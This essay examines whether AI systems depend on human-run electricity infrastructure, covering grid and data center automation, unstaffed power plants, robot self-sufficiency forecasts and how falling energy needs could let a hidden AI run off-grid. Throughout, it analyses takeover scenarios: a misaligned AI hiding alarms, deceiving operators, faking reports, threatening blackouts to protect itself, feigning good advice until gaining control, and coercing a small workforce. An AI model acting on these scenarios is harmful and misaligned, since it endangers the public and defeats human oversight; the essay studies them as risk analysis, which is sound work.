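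Even without AI, software failures have left operators unaware of trouble on their grid. On August 14, 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators didn't notice. Over the next two hours, lines went out of service while the operators believed the system was in reasonable shape. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A misaligned AI that filtered alarms could hide trouble in the same way, even if it had no authority to operate equipment.

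One expert said that most utilities would be unable to trace afterward what information an AI had used, what actions it had taken or why, according to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Wilden also reports that uneven and unauditable results are holding back wider use, so utilities seem to treat this as a reason for caution.

In September 2026, New York decided to make utilities report on their AI use twice a year, one of the first such requirements in the country, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service among the current uses. None of these uses gives an AI control of a breaker, but the regulators were worried about a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026,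 *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

### Power plants with nobody inside

Power plants have been highly automated for a long time. After one command, a gas turbine's controller can spin up the shaft, light the fuel, match the generator to the grid's frequency and connect it. It also shuts the turbine down if vibration or temperature gets too high. AI has mostly been added to these existing controls. Power Magazine describes systems that combine sensor readings with records of past failures to predict faults and send human crews where they are most useful.

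Siemens Energy, which sells plant controls, says that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data (Larson, 2026, *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*). An AI needs data from the plant to predict a fault, but a badly designed connection for supplying that data could also let an attacker in.

Many hydroelectric plants have no permanent staff. An operator in a distant control center starts the turbines and adjusts the flow of water, and crews visit to inspect and repair the equipment. Some small gas plants that run only when demand is high work similarly. Large gas plants, which often also have boilers and a steam turbine, usually keep a crew on site around the clock. Regulators have proposed letting some microreactors run remotely too.

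Remote operation doesn't require AI, but it changes how people would carry out a deliberate cutoff. One operator can stop several plants in minutes if the communications link and control software work. If an AI has tampered with either, someone has to drive to each plant and stop it by hand, and a hydro plant may be hours from the nearest crew. An AI could also deceive a remote operator more easily, because the operator has only the screen to go by. A worker beside a turbine can hear it running even when the screen shows that it has stopped.

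### Data center cooling

Google's data centers are the best-documented case of AI moving from advice to control. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that suggested ways to save energy on cooling, and staff decided whether to follow its recommendations. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* puts the saving at 40 percent of cooling energy.

By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, it received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the AI discarded any combinations that it was unsure about or that broke its safety limits. It sent the best remaining settings to the data center, where a local control system checked them against its own limits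 before applying them.

The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent after nine months. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the possible savings. Staff could end AI control at any time, and the data center would return to its ordinary rules.

Other companies have since adopted the idea. Jim Gao, one of the DeepMind engineers, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for cooling systems. Meta reported in 2024 that a similar approach had cut its supply fans' energy use by 20 percent in a pilot. Companies publish little about how many of their data centers use AI to control cooling, so it is hard to tell how common direct control has become.

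The electrical equipment mostly follows simpler rules. Some of the controls that moved data centers in Virginia to backup power in 2024 just counted voltage dips. A person who wanted to stop the chips could turn off the pumps by hand, no matter what software normally runs them.

### Data centers that respond to the grid

When the grid is short of electricity, software can also reduce a data center's power use by slowing or pausing computing jobs that can wait. The startup Emerald AI has tested this in several places.

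Emerald AI's software managed 256 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. The strictest of its four job categories allowed no slowdown, and the others allowed average performance to fall by up to 10, 25 or 50 percent over three to six hours (Coskun 2025). On May 3, 2025, a hot day with heavy air-conditioning use, the cluster lowered its power use by 25 percent over 15 minutes and kept it there for three hours. Customers can label their own jobs, or Emerald's AI agents can predict which ones can wait, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*.

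A test in London in December 2025 was more demanding. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that the software responded correctly to more than 200 simulated grid events over five days. It reduced power use by up to 40 percent, sustained some reductions for up to 10 hours, and once cut power use by 30 percent in about 30 seconds. The organizations that announced these results have an interest in the technology, and both National Grid and NVIDIA have invested in Emerald.

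The London cluster had 96 GPUs, which would draw roughly 200 kW. The partners plan to use the same approach at Aurora, a Virginia site of nearly 100 MW, about 500 times the London cluster's draw. In a California pilot announced in April 2026, the utility itself will use the software. Silicon Valley Power, owned by the city of Santa Clara, will use Emerald's platform to help dispatch flexible data centers when the grid needs it, according to the American Public Power Association. Construction Dive reports that utilities and data center operators still have to settle who controls the flexible load.

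The software is designed to keep important jobs running, not to deliberately cut off an AI, and a developer would probably label its most capable model as important. A misaligned AI with access to the software could also report a power reduction that hadn't happened, although the utility's own meter would show that the report was false.

The greater danger is that an AI could use data centers to disturb the grid. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert after large computing sites unexpectedly disconnected from the grid or rapidly changed their power use. The alert required grid companies to take seven actions, according to Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks*.

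Those drops were accidental, but an AI that controlled enough computers could cause one on purpose. The Texas grid operator has put the danger point at a sudden loss of about 2,600 MW of demand. An AI that could cut data centers' power use by 40 percent, the reduction seen in London, would have to control 6,500 MW of data centers to reach that point. An AI that could switch the computers off completely would need only 2,600 MW. Today's trials are far too small for either, but a few companies could control that much computing in Texas within several years.

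### Will people hand over more control?

*Takeover Not Required* argues that AI won't need to seize infrastructure because people will hand it over willingly. The essay was published as one author's view by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. The essay gives the example of two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One employs a team to understand every recommendation before acting on it, and the other just makes the trades. If the AI is better than human traders, the careless firm makes far more money, and careful firms lose out.

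This argument is less convincing for a grid operator than for an investment firm. No rival can take PJM's customers by removing the humans from its own control room, and a single mistake could black out a city. The argument fits data centers better, because they compete with one another and their owners benefit directly from faster or cheaper operation.

DeepMind's cooling system also suggests that people may give AI direct control to save effort as well as to compete. Gamble and Gao say that the data center's operators asked whether they could get the savings automatically, because carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. The change to automatic control took about two years. California's outage reviewers could ask for the same change if the agents' advice proved reliable. That would be sensible if mistakes were the only concern, but an AI hiding its aims would also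 have a strong reason to give good advice until it gained control.

### Could people still run the grid by hand?

An AI that could hack the grid's controls wouldn't need anyone's permission to use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the best AI models, with their safeguards off, can break into a well-secured company network without human help.

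A capable AI could then threaten people's electricity to protect its own. Blacking out the grid would be risky for an AI that ran on it, but an AI at an off-grid site could black out a city and keep running. Its gas supply might still depend on wells and processing plants that use grid power, so a long blackout could eventually stop it too.

NERC's mandatory security rules require utilities to put critical control systems behind guarded network boundaries and limit who can access them. But the rules mainly cover the high-voltage grid and leave out most local power lines and the equipment inside data centers.

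Protection relays give some security even if an attacker takes over the control room, because they act on their own measurements. Older mechanical relays have no software to hack, but many newer ones are digital and connected to a network. If an AI overloaded a line, a relay would disconnect it to protect the equipment. Customers might still lose power, but they would get it back much sooner than if the equipment had burned out.

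When remote control fails, the last defense is workers who can operate substations by hand. In December 2015, hackers took over control computers at three Ukrainian utilities and opened breakers at around 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged equipment that the utilities needed for remote control. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. More than two months later, workers still had to operate some breakers manually.

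The Ukrainian utilities could do this because they had enough people who knew how. A more automated utility might have fewer crews and less practice. When hackers struck Colonial Pipeline in 2021, many of the employees who could run the line by hand were close to retirement. Khuhro reports that grid operators, too, often have less experience with unfamiliar conditions than their predecessors. This is one reason utilities want AI to help operators, but operators who rely on it will get even less practice.

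Restoring a grid after a total blackout takes more skill than opening a breaker. Operators must begin with plants that can start without outside power, then reconnect lines and customers in small steps so that supply and demand stay balanced. US utilities must keep restoration plans and train for them, which preserves some of the skill. If the training included drills without AI tools, operators would keep more of that skill, and managers would learn how many people they need to keep.

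## How long would the power last without human workers?

The idea that an AI depends on people for upkeep assumes that its power would fail if they stopped maintaining the power system. Nobody has tested this on a national grid. Estimates of how long the power would last come from engineers' judgment and from records of how often fully staffed power plants break down.

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* gives the most detailed estimate. Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power plant control rooms, wrote it in about 2004 to answer a reader of The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column. The table gives Una's figures for the United States and Canada if nearly all workers disappeared within a few hours. Una gave no figures for wind or off-grid solar, so those two rows are rough guesses based on how the equipment normally works.

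| Source | How long it might run | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, or no coal in the bunkers |
| Gas turbine with a steam turbine attached | 1 to 2 days | A fault in the steam equipment, or low gas pressure |
| Gas turbine alone | About 3 days, if the gas keeps flowing | Low gas pressure, since most pipelines would hold for only 1 to 3 days |
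| Nuclear | A few days to a week | An automatic shutdown that nobody is there to reverse |
| Hydro | Days to weeks | An equipment fault, since the water could last for months |
| Wind | Weeks or months for many turbines, but only with a working grid | Loss of the grid |
| Off-grid solar and batteries | Weeks to years | A failure in the cooling, switchgear or inverters |
| The grid as a whole | Less than 24 hours in most areas | Plants tripping one after another |

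Coal plants would fail first because they need constant attention. In Una's experience, operators have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Someone also has to push coal onto a conveyor with a bulldozer, and a plant might start losing power two to four hours after that stops.

Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours and an unstable grid within 12. Relays would automatically disconnect some customers as plants failed, which would slow the collapse. But nobody would start replacement plants or reroute power around overloaded lines.

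Ordinary breakdowns would take longer to black out the grid. Utility Dive reports that conventional power plants had a forced outage rate of 9.2 percent in 2025, when it had rarely exceeded 8 percent before. This is roughly the share of the time that unplanned problems kept them from running. In the simplest model, a plant is either running or under repair, so

outage rate = repair time ÷ (running time + repair time).

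If the average repair took two days, an outage rate of 9.2 percent would mean a plant ran about 20 days between failures. Without repairs, about 5 percent of plants would fail on the first day, 30 percent within a week and nearly 80 percent within a month. Grids normally have enough spare capacity to survive a 5 percent loss, so a collapse within 24 hours would come mainly from a lack of operators and fuel.

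The power could go out sooner if many generators failed at once. Murphy, Apt and colleagues (2018), in *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America*, studied about 8,000 generating units and found that failures in most regions coincided more often than chance would explain, even excluding the worst storms. Unplanned problems took out an average of 2.8 to 6.3 percent of capacity, depending on the region, but 22.6 percent at the worst moment in one region.

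Una's estimate is also more than 20 years old. Coal produced about half of US electricity then and produces less than a fifth now. The gas plants that have replaced much of it need fewer people on site but depend on pipelines. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says fossil fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours, but it cites no test and argues for small local grids.

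### Days or months?

People who argue about AI risk on internet forums make very different assumptions about how long the power would last. Some expect the grid to collapse within days and conclude that an AI that killed everyone would be killing itself. Others reply that dams and nuclear plants can run unattended for weeks or months, and solar panels for much longer.

The engineering estimates support the first group's view of the grid. They also support the claim that hydroelectric plants would run for "weeks", but not the claim that nuclear plants would run for "months". The two nuclear operators Una asked thought a modern plant might run unattended for a few days to a week.

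A nuclear plant would probably not last even that long if the grid collapsed. With nowhere to send its power, the reactor would normally shut down automatically, and diesel generators would take over the cooling pumps. US plants typically store about a week of fuel for those generators. After that, the reactor's fuel could overheat and melt, and an AI might be unable to restart the plant later.

The forum users are partly talking about different power supplies. In one exchange, someone who had said the AI's power would last two weeks at most dropped the objection after realizing that the AI had its own solar panels. We can infer little from a grid collapse about how long a site that doesn't use the grid would keep its power.

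An off-grid gas site would probably run out of fuel long before its engines failed. New engines can run for more than two years before their first major overhaul, but Una's experts estimated that most pipelines would keep supplying gas for only one to three days. A site that cut its load might last longer. If a main pipeline held 400 million cubic feet of gas and a 100 MW plant was its only remaining customer, the plant could run for ten days on half of that gas, burning about 20 million cubic feet a day.

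The power could last much longer if staff prepared the grid first. Una also considers a slower disaster, in which staff split the grid into islands, cut off areas that don't need power and disable alarms that might shut down a plant unnecessarily. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on average, which could last six months or more at lower output. Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refueling.

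An AI that had broken into the grid's controls could do much of the switching itself, but it could not drive the bulldozers that move coal at a power plant or haul water away from gas wells. Hydroelectric plants would suit it best, because operators already run many of them remotely and rain refills the reservoirs. A dam that supplied only one data center might keep running until debris blocked the intake or a part wore out.

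### Operators who lived at work

In spring 2020, New York's grid operator, NYISO, feared that COVID-19 would leave it short of control room staff. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 volunteers moved into its two control centers on March 23 and lived there for eight weeks. Thirty-one were grid operators, and the rest were managers, maintenance workers and kitchen staff.

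Seven operators worked each 12-hour shift to balance supply and demand for nearly 20 million people, according to NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020). The day and night shifts worked at separate sites about 15 miles apart so that one infection would not reach everybody. Filling seven posts around the clock takes about 29 people working 40 hours a week, so NYISO had few operators to spare. At the same ratio, a little over 500 people could balance supply and demand for the whole United States.

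Control room operators would be hard to replace quickly. Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* reports that the job takes months of training, on software that shows tens of thousands of readings and updates them every six seconds. If both of NYISO's control centers had failed, two large utilities, Con Ed and National Grid, would each have taken control of the grid in half the state. NYISO practices this handover every year, but it works only because the utilities have trained operators too.

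Other companies made similar plans. Ebbs (2020), in *To keep the lights on during COVID-19 emergency, power company workers sequester*, reported that Tallahassee's city utility set up trailers for its workers. The Electricity Forum quotes industry guidance that losing more than a third of an organization's shift supervisors could compromise its operations, because supervisors can commonly fill any post in the control room.

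Power plants needed a wider range of people. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, found that every plant counted its operators as essential, and that some also counted mechanics, chemists, fuel handlers or engineers. Past emergency plans called for moving staff on site after a plant lost, for example, 40 percent of its control room operators or 20 percent of its instrument technicians. In 2020 some plants moved staff on site well before that point. They typically housed two shifts for 14 days and kept two more at home to relieve them.

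NYISO's 31 operators directed more than 700 generating units and 11,000 miles of transmission lines, but other companies' crews kept that equipment working. New York's power system could therefore fail if just those 31 people stopped coming to work, but keeping it running takes many more people.

Control room work may also be one of the easier jobs for an AI to take over, since it consists largely of reading screens and giving instructions. Repair crews would be harder to replace because they do physical work on the equipment.

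During the lockdown, daytime demand in New York fell so low that voltages could rise too far, and operators had to concentrate on keeping them within safe limits. If everyone died, demand would fall much further, and nobody would be there to correct the voltage.

### Cotra's milestones

An AI that survived the first blackout would still be far from what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In Cotra's January 2026 description, robots would have to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings. To keep multiplying, the AIs would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build new power plants. They could run more copies by making their software more efficient, but only up to a point.

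If everyone died while people were still maintaining the power plants, even very capable AIs that knew how to do the work might struggle to build the robots they needed before the power failed. Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divided the path into three stages, each defined by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people, or all the AIs, stopped working in it.

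- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines could still produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Cotra thinks giving up modern machinery would probably cut harvests by well over 90 percent, but without people the machines would produce nothing. For electricity, a region whose plants produce 100 GW would have reached adequacy if everyone left and robots could keep just 2 GW running indefinitely. A dam that ran for only three weeks would not be enough.

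Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not be shocked if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. Those AIs could learn physical skills quickly, so production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and deploying AI widely enough.

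Adequacy in production is the important stage for upkeep dependence. At that stage, machines can just manage to keep some of an AI's power and chips going, so the AI could survive without people, even if human workers would still make the system run much better.

### Lee's reply

Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take far longer. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives.

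One reason is Lee's experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had seen Starship's delivery robots bring lunch to people on a university campus, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that poor reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back.

Durability matters even more if robots have to repair one another. A human body can work for decades, while Lee describes prototypes that need repair after a few days. The cost to a fleet of robots is

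share of labor spent on repairs = hours per repair ÷ hours between breakdowns.

If a robot worked for 100 hours between breakdowns and another robot took 10 hours to fix it, repairs would use a tenth of the fleet's labor. If each repair took 100 hours, the fleet could do nothing else. The robots would also need spare parts, which people or machines would have to make.

Lee's other main reason is tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Power plants would probably be easier to restart, since the technology is older and more people understand it, but each plant has its own history of repairs and workarounds.

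Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error. Trial and error is riskier in a power plant than in a chip factory, where a failed experiment may only waste some silicon. An AI learning to repair its only turbine could destroy it, and would have to finish the repair before its backup power ran out.

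Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are not good enough either. But he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if people redesigned machines to suit them.

### How many people would an AI have to keep?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She thinks millions of robots could cut that number to a few thousand, while Lee would still expect tens of millions. He argues that if a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99 percent of a job, someone has to be at that mine to do the rest.

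Lee's number is more convincing for a whole industrial economy, which is what both of them are counting, than for an AI that only wants to keep one site running while it builds more robots. An AI with a large stock of spare parts might get by for several years with the 500 to 800 people a typical US nuclear plant employs, although they would need food, water and medical care.

The difference affects how much being useful would protect people. Cotra points out that once the AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on a small group it had coerced or on willing helpers. It would be much harder to control tens of millions of workers in many countries without some noticing what was happening and refusing to work.

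### Could robots repair a power plant?

When Cotra and Lee spoke, companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra said they were not very useful yet. Lee said a simpler robot was cheaper and more durable for most tasks, and could do 90 percent of the work as long as a person set a box of parts next to it. Cotra saw promise in Google DeepMind's videos from the previous year, which showed robots handling slight changes in their surroundings. If that technology stopped improving over the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for robots.

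Repairing a power plant would demand much more. A mechanic has to find the fault, make the equipment safe, loosen bolts that may have seized, lift out heavy components and line up the replacements precisely. Success rates also fall quickly when a job has many steps. If a repair had 20 steps and a robot succeeded at each one 95 percent of the time, it would complete the whole job without an error only

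0.95²⁰ = 36 percent of the time.

If a robot succeeded at each step 80 percent of the time, it would complete the job only about 1 percent of the time. These figures are too pessimistic for mistakes that do no damage, because robots can often try again, but trying again doesn't undo the damage from a mistake like dropping a bolt into a turbine.

Short videos don't show how long a robot works between repairs, so they aren't evidence against Lee's point about durability. Lee plans to watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost, and how easily they can be repaired. He says a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. Cotra wants someone to map which jobs in chip factories and power production people still do, and to track how that changes.

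Even very good robots would take time to build. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates plausible production rates from past cases, factory construction times and the supply of components. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year, a figure Cotra mentions, and nothing stopped them from doubling their output every year, they would have made a million in total by the seventh year and 100 million by the fourteenth. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, so Lee and Cotra are not far apart on how long this stage would take, though they disagree more about whether it has begun.

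### Would one surviving site be enough?

A common reply to the argument that an AI would need people to maintain the grid is that the AI needs only one place with power, chips and robots, and can rebuild from there. One forum user puts the minimum at a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. Another imagines a single AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, which collect more chips and panels from empty houses.

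The reply is right that the AI would inherit the world's warehouses, vehicles, tools and computers. Chips can last for decades, especially in storage, so the AI might not have to make new ones for a long time. When it did, it could use slow, expensive methods that are easier to set up than today's chip factories.

The number of possible sites also helps the AI. Suppose 300 sites each had a 1 percent chance of running untended for a year. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them lasted would be

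1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent.

But the sites would share many weaknesses. A hundred gas-powered sites could fail in the same few days if pipeline pressure dropped, and sites with the same model of inverter or pump could have the same defect. Murphy and colleagues found that ordinary power plants also fail in clusters, even with people there to repair them. So the true probability could be much lower than 95 percent.

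A site that kept its power would also need robots that could work outside the building. Without them, the AI could think and send messages but could not replace a pump or fetch a spare part. At a solar-powered site, the AI might have years to design better robots, but it could not build the first one. With a few dozen capable robots and plenty of spare parts, its chances would be much better, because the robots could repair each other and bring in more equipment.

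In late 2026, the AI would still seem to lack robots that can do general repairs. Several sites already have both off-grid power and AI chips, but no known site also has such robots. An AI that could wait would therefore have a strong reason to do so. Companies may eventually put these robots in their data centers and power plants to save on labor, and the AI would then have a site that could survive without human workers, with no need to build anything in secret.

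## Does the check weaken as AI needs less energy?

As AI becomes more efficient, it can run on a smaller power supply, which weakens both the deliberate cutoff and upkeep dependence. How much they weaken depends on what the AI is trying to do, because training a leading model takes far more power than running a copy of it.

### Power for training, for one copy and for many

The largest training run of known size produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's H100 chip, which analysts use as a unit of AI computing, can do about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. Suppose the chips averaged 40 percent of that speed and the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It would have needed

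5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) = about 145,000 H100s.

The New Carlisle data center has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 GW, or 1.6 kW per H100. At that ratio, the run would have drawn about 230 MW. Newer runs are probably larger, because the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Running a model takes much less. NVIDIA reports that one megawatt of its GB300 chips can serve 61,400 coding agents at once, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each agent therefore uses

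1,000,000 W ÷ 61,400 = 16 W.

That figure comes from a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the figure counts only the chips and their memory, leaving out cooling, networking and other processors. NVIDIA also gives 57.5 agents per chip, so a rack of 72 chips would serve about 4,140. If the rack draws 170 kW including cooling, each agent needs about 41 W, roughly as much as a laptop.

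The most capable models need more power per agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents. If the same chips ran today's best models instead, they could do the work of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40, so this work would take only 33 to 167 million agents. Each would need 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent and would draw about 0.5 to 2.3 kW.

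| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Today's most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| One more copy on a busy system | 41 W | 0.5 to 2.3 kW |
| 1,000 copies | 41 kW | 0.5 to 2.3 MW |
| 1 million copies | 41 MW | 0.5 to 2.3 GW |

These figures are low because thousands of copies share the same machines. A copy running alone still needs enough memory for the whole model. Kimi K3, another downloadable Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Storing them at even half a byte each would take 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of the newest GPUs could hold the model, but it would draw up to about 14 kW whether it served one copy or many.

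The number of copies an AI would need depends on its plan. A thousand could run a serious hacking campaign, while managing an economy of robots might take many millions. Cutting power to large sites would probably prevent an AI from training a bigger successor or running millions of copies of a top model, but it might not stop a thousand copies, which could fit in a small building.

### Why the energy for a fixed ability falls

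Better chips are one reason AI needs less energy for a given task, though chips alone improve fairly slowly. Epoch AI found that between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled each year. Operations per watt therefore rose only about 1.25-fold a year.

Better ways of running a model on those chips can save much more. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, GB300 systems served over 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. That comparison probably overstates the GB300's advantage, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 setup. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a further gain of more than tenfold per watt with the next generation.

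A hidden AI might not get much of this benefit. The GB300 system is more efficient partly because it links 72 chips and spreads a model's work across them, which helps when thousands of agents are active. Someone running one copy on one server would still have to power the whole server.

Better algorithms save energy at any scale because they need fewer operations to reach the same answer. Many large models, for example, now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the word fragment that a model reads or writes. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model learns to imitate much of what the larger one does but takes a fraction of the computation to run.

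### How fast is it falling?

If a system needs *P*₀ watts today and the requirement halves every *T* years, then after *t* years it needs

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*T*).

Take a system that draws 10 MW, enough for roughly 4,000 to 20,000 copies of today's best models. If *T* is six months, five years contain ten halvings, and the same work would need

10,000 kW ÷ 2¹⁰ = 9.8 kW.

That is less than the eight-GPU server draws.

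Most measured rates of decline are for AI's price, not its energy use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In one case, it fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per science question in under 18 months. The decline slowed with time after a score was first reached, to 32 percent a quarter after two years.

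Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted AI companies' posted prices for quality and found a much slower decline, equivalent to halving about every 11 months. Zhu's result depends heavily on which benchmarks measure quality.

| What fell or improved | Change per year | Halving time | 10 MW to 10 kW |
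|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| The same, two years after a model first reaches the score | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months | 4.5 years |
| Price of fixed performance (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Quality-adjusted posted price (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 11.4 months | 9.5 years |
| Energy per operation in leading supercomputers (Epoch AI) | 1.25-fold | 3.1 years | 31 years |

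The last column assumes that energy use falls as fast as price, which is doubtful. At $100 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt, the SemiAnalysis estimate used earlier, a kilowatt-hour of inference sells for more than $11, while the electricity costs perhaps 10 cents. Competition could therefore cut prices a long way without saving any energy. The supercomputer figure understates how quickly energy use falls, because it leaves out better algorithms and smaller models. A halving time of six months is a plausible guess between the two.

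The formula also holds a model's ability fixed, but developers tend to use the savings to build more capable models that need more computing. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use many more tokens. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on Artificial Analysis's test of office work.

Progress might also slow after a large-scale cutoff. Researchers need big computers to find better algorithms and to train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so a hidden AI that had lost access to those computers couldn't count on the halving every six months to continue.

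### What already runs on one machine?

Downloadable models, also called open-weight models, give an idea of how soon an ability spreads beyond the leading developers' data centers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

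Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and its *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones, so public scores may make downloadable models look better than they are. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

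Even so, people outside the leading companies can usually get a model as good as the best public one within a year. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, nobody can recall it.

Such a model may not even need AI chips. Ergo, as Raschka lists it, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At half a byte per parameter, which may cost some accuracy, the whole model takes up 550 gigabytes and fits in the ordinary memory of a large server. For each token, the server has to read 27.5 gigabytes. If it can read 500 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most

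500 ÷ 27.5 = 18 tokens a second.

That is slow for an agent that has to work through long documents, but much faster than a person types. The server might draw about 1 kW, a little less than an average American home. With the same ratios as the Colorado solar design, it would need around 10 kW of panels and less than 30 kWh of batteries. The panels would fit on a large house and the batteries inside it. Nobody could identify that site from satellite images or a grid operator's list of large customers.

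A system this small may be able to do real damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to work out which flaws they repaired. At $11 per kilowatt-hour, $1,000 pays for about 90 kWh, or less than seven hours on a 14 kW server. Downloadable models usually sell for less, so the energy used could be several times higher, but one server could still do the work in a few days.

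### Would the larger systems win?

An AI running in a house would face opponents with far more computing power. AI's total power use hasn't fallen even though each task takes less energy, because companies run more copies and build bigger models. OpenAI tripled its data center power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The most capable AI will therefore probably stay at large sites that people can find.

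Suppose a hidden site had 1 MW of GB300 systems and ran 24,000 DeepSeek agents. On Li and Bye's estimate, the world's new chips could run almost 80,000 times as many. A better algorithm would let both run more agents without changing that ratio. New chips would widen it, because a hidden site can't easily order them. At the growth rate Li measures in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents would multiply by almost 100 in three more years.

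Defenders could use this capacity to find and fix software flaws before the hidden AI found them, watch networks for its activity, and search for the machines it was using. They could also train better models. The 100-day run in the Grok 4 example would use about 550 million kWh, and a 10 kW site would need more than 6,000 years to use that much. Even if the energy needed for the run halved ten times, the site would need about six years, and by then the defenders' models would have improved too.

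By the estimates above, a stolen model could start work at once on hardware that would be useless for training its successor. This supports people in online debates about AI takeover who argue that a shortage of well-connected chips limits training much more than running a finished model. Others conclude from the same shortage that an AI outside the big companies' data centers could do little.

It is also unclear how much the defenders' numbers would help. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel dramatically increases what AI can do. If Naam is right, a billion defending agents might not be much better than a million at solving a hard problem, such as designing a vaccine for a new virus. The extra agents would still help with work that divides easily, such as checking millions of programs for flaws.

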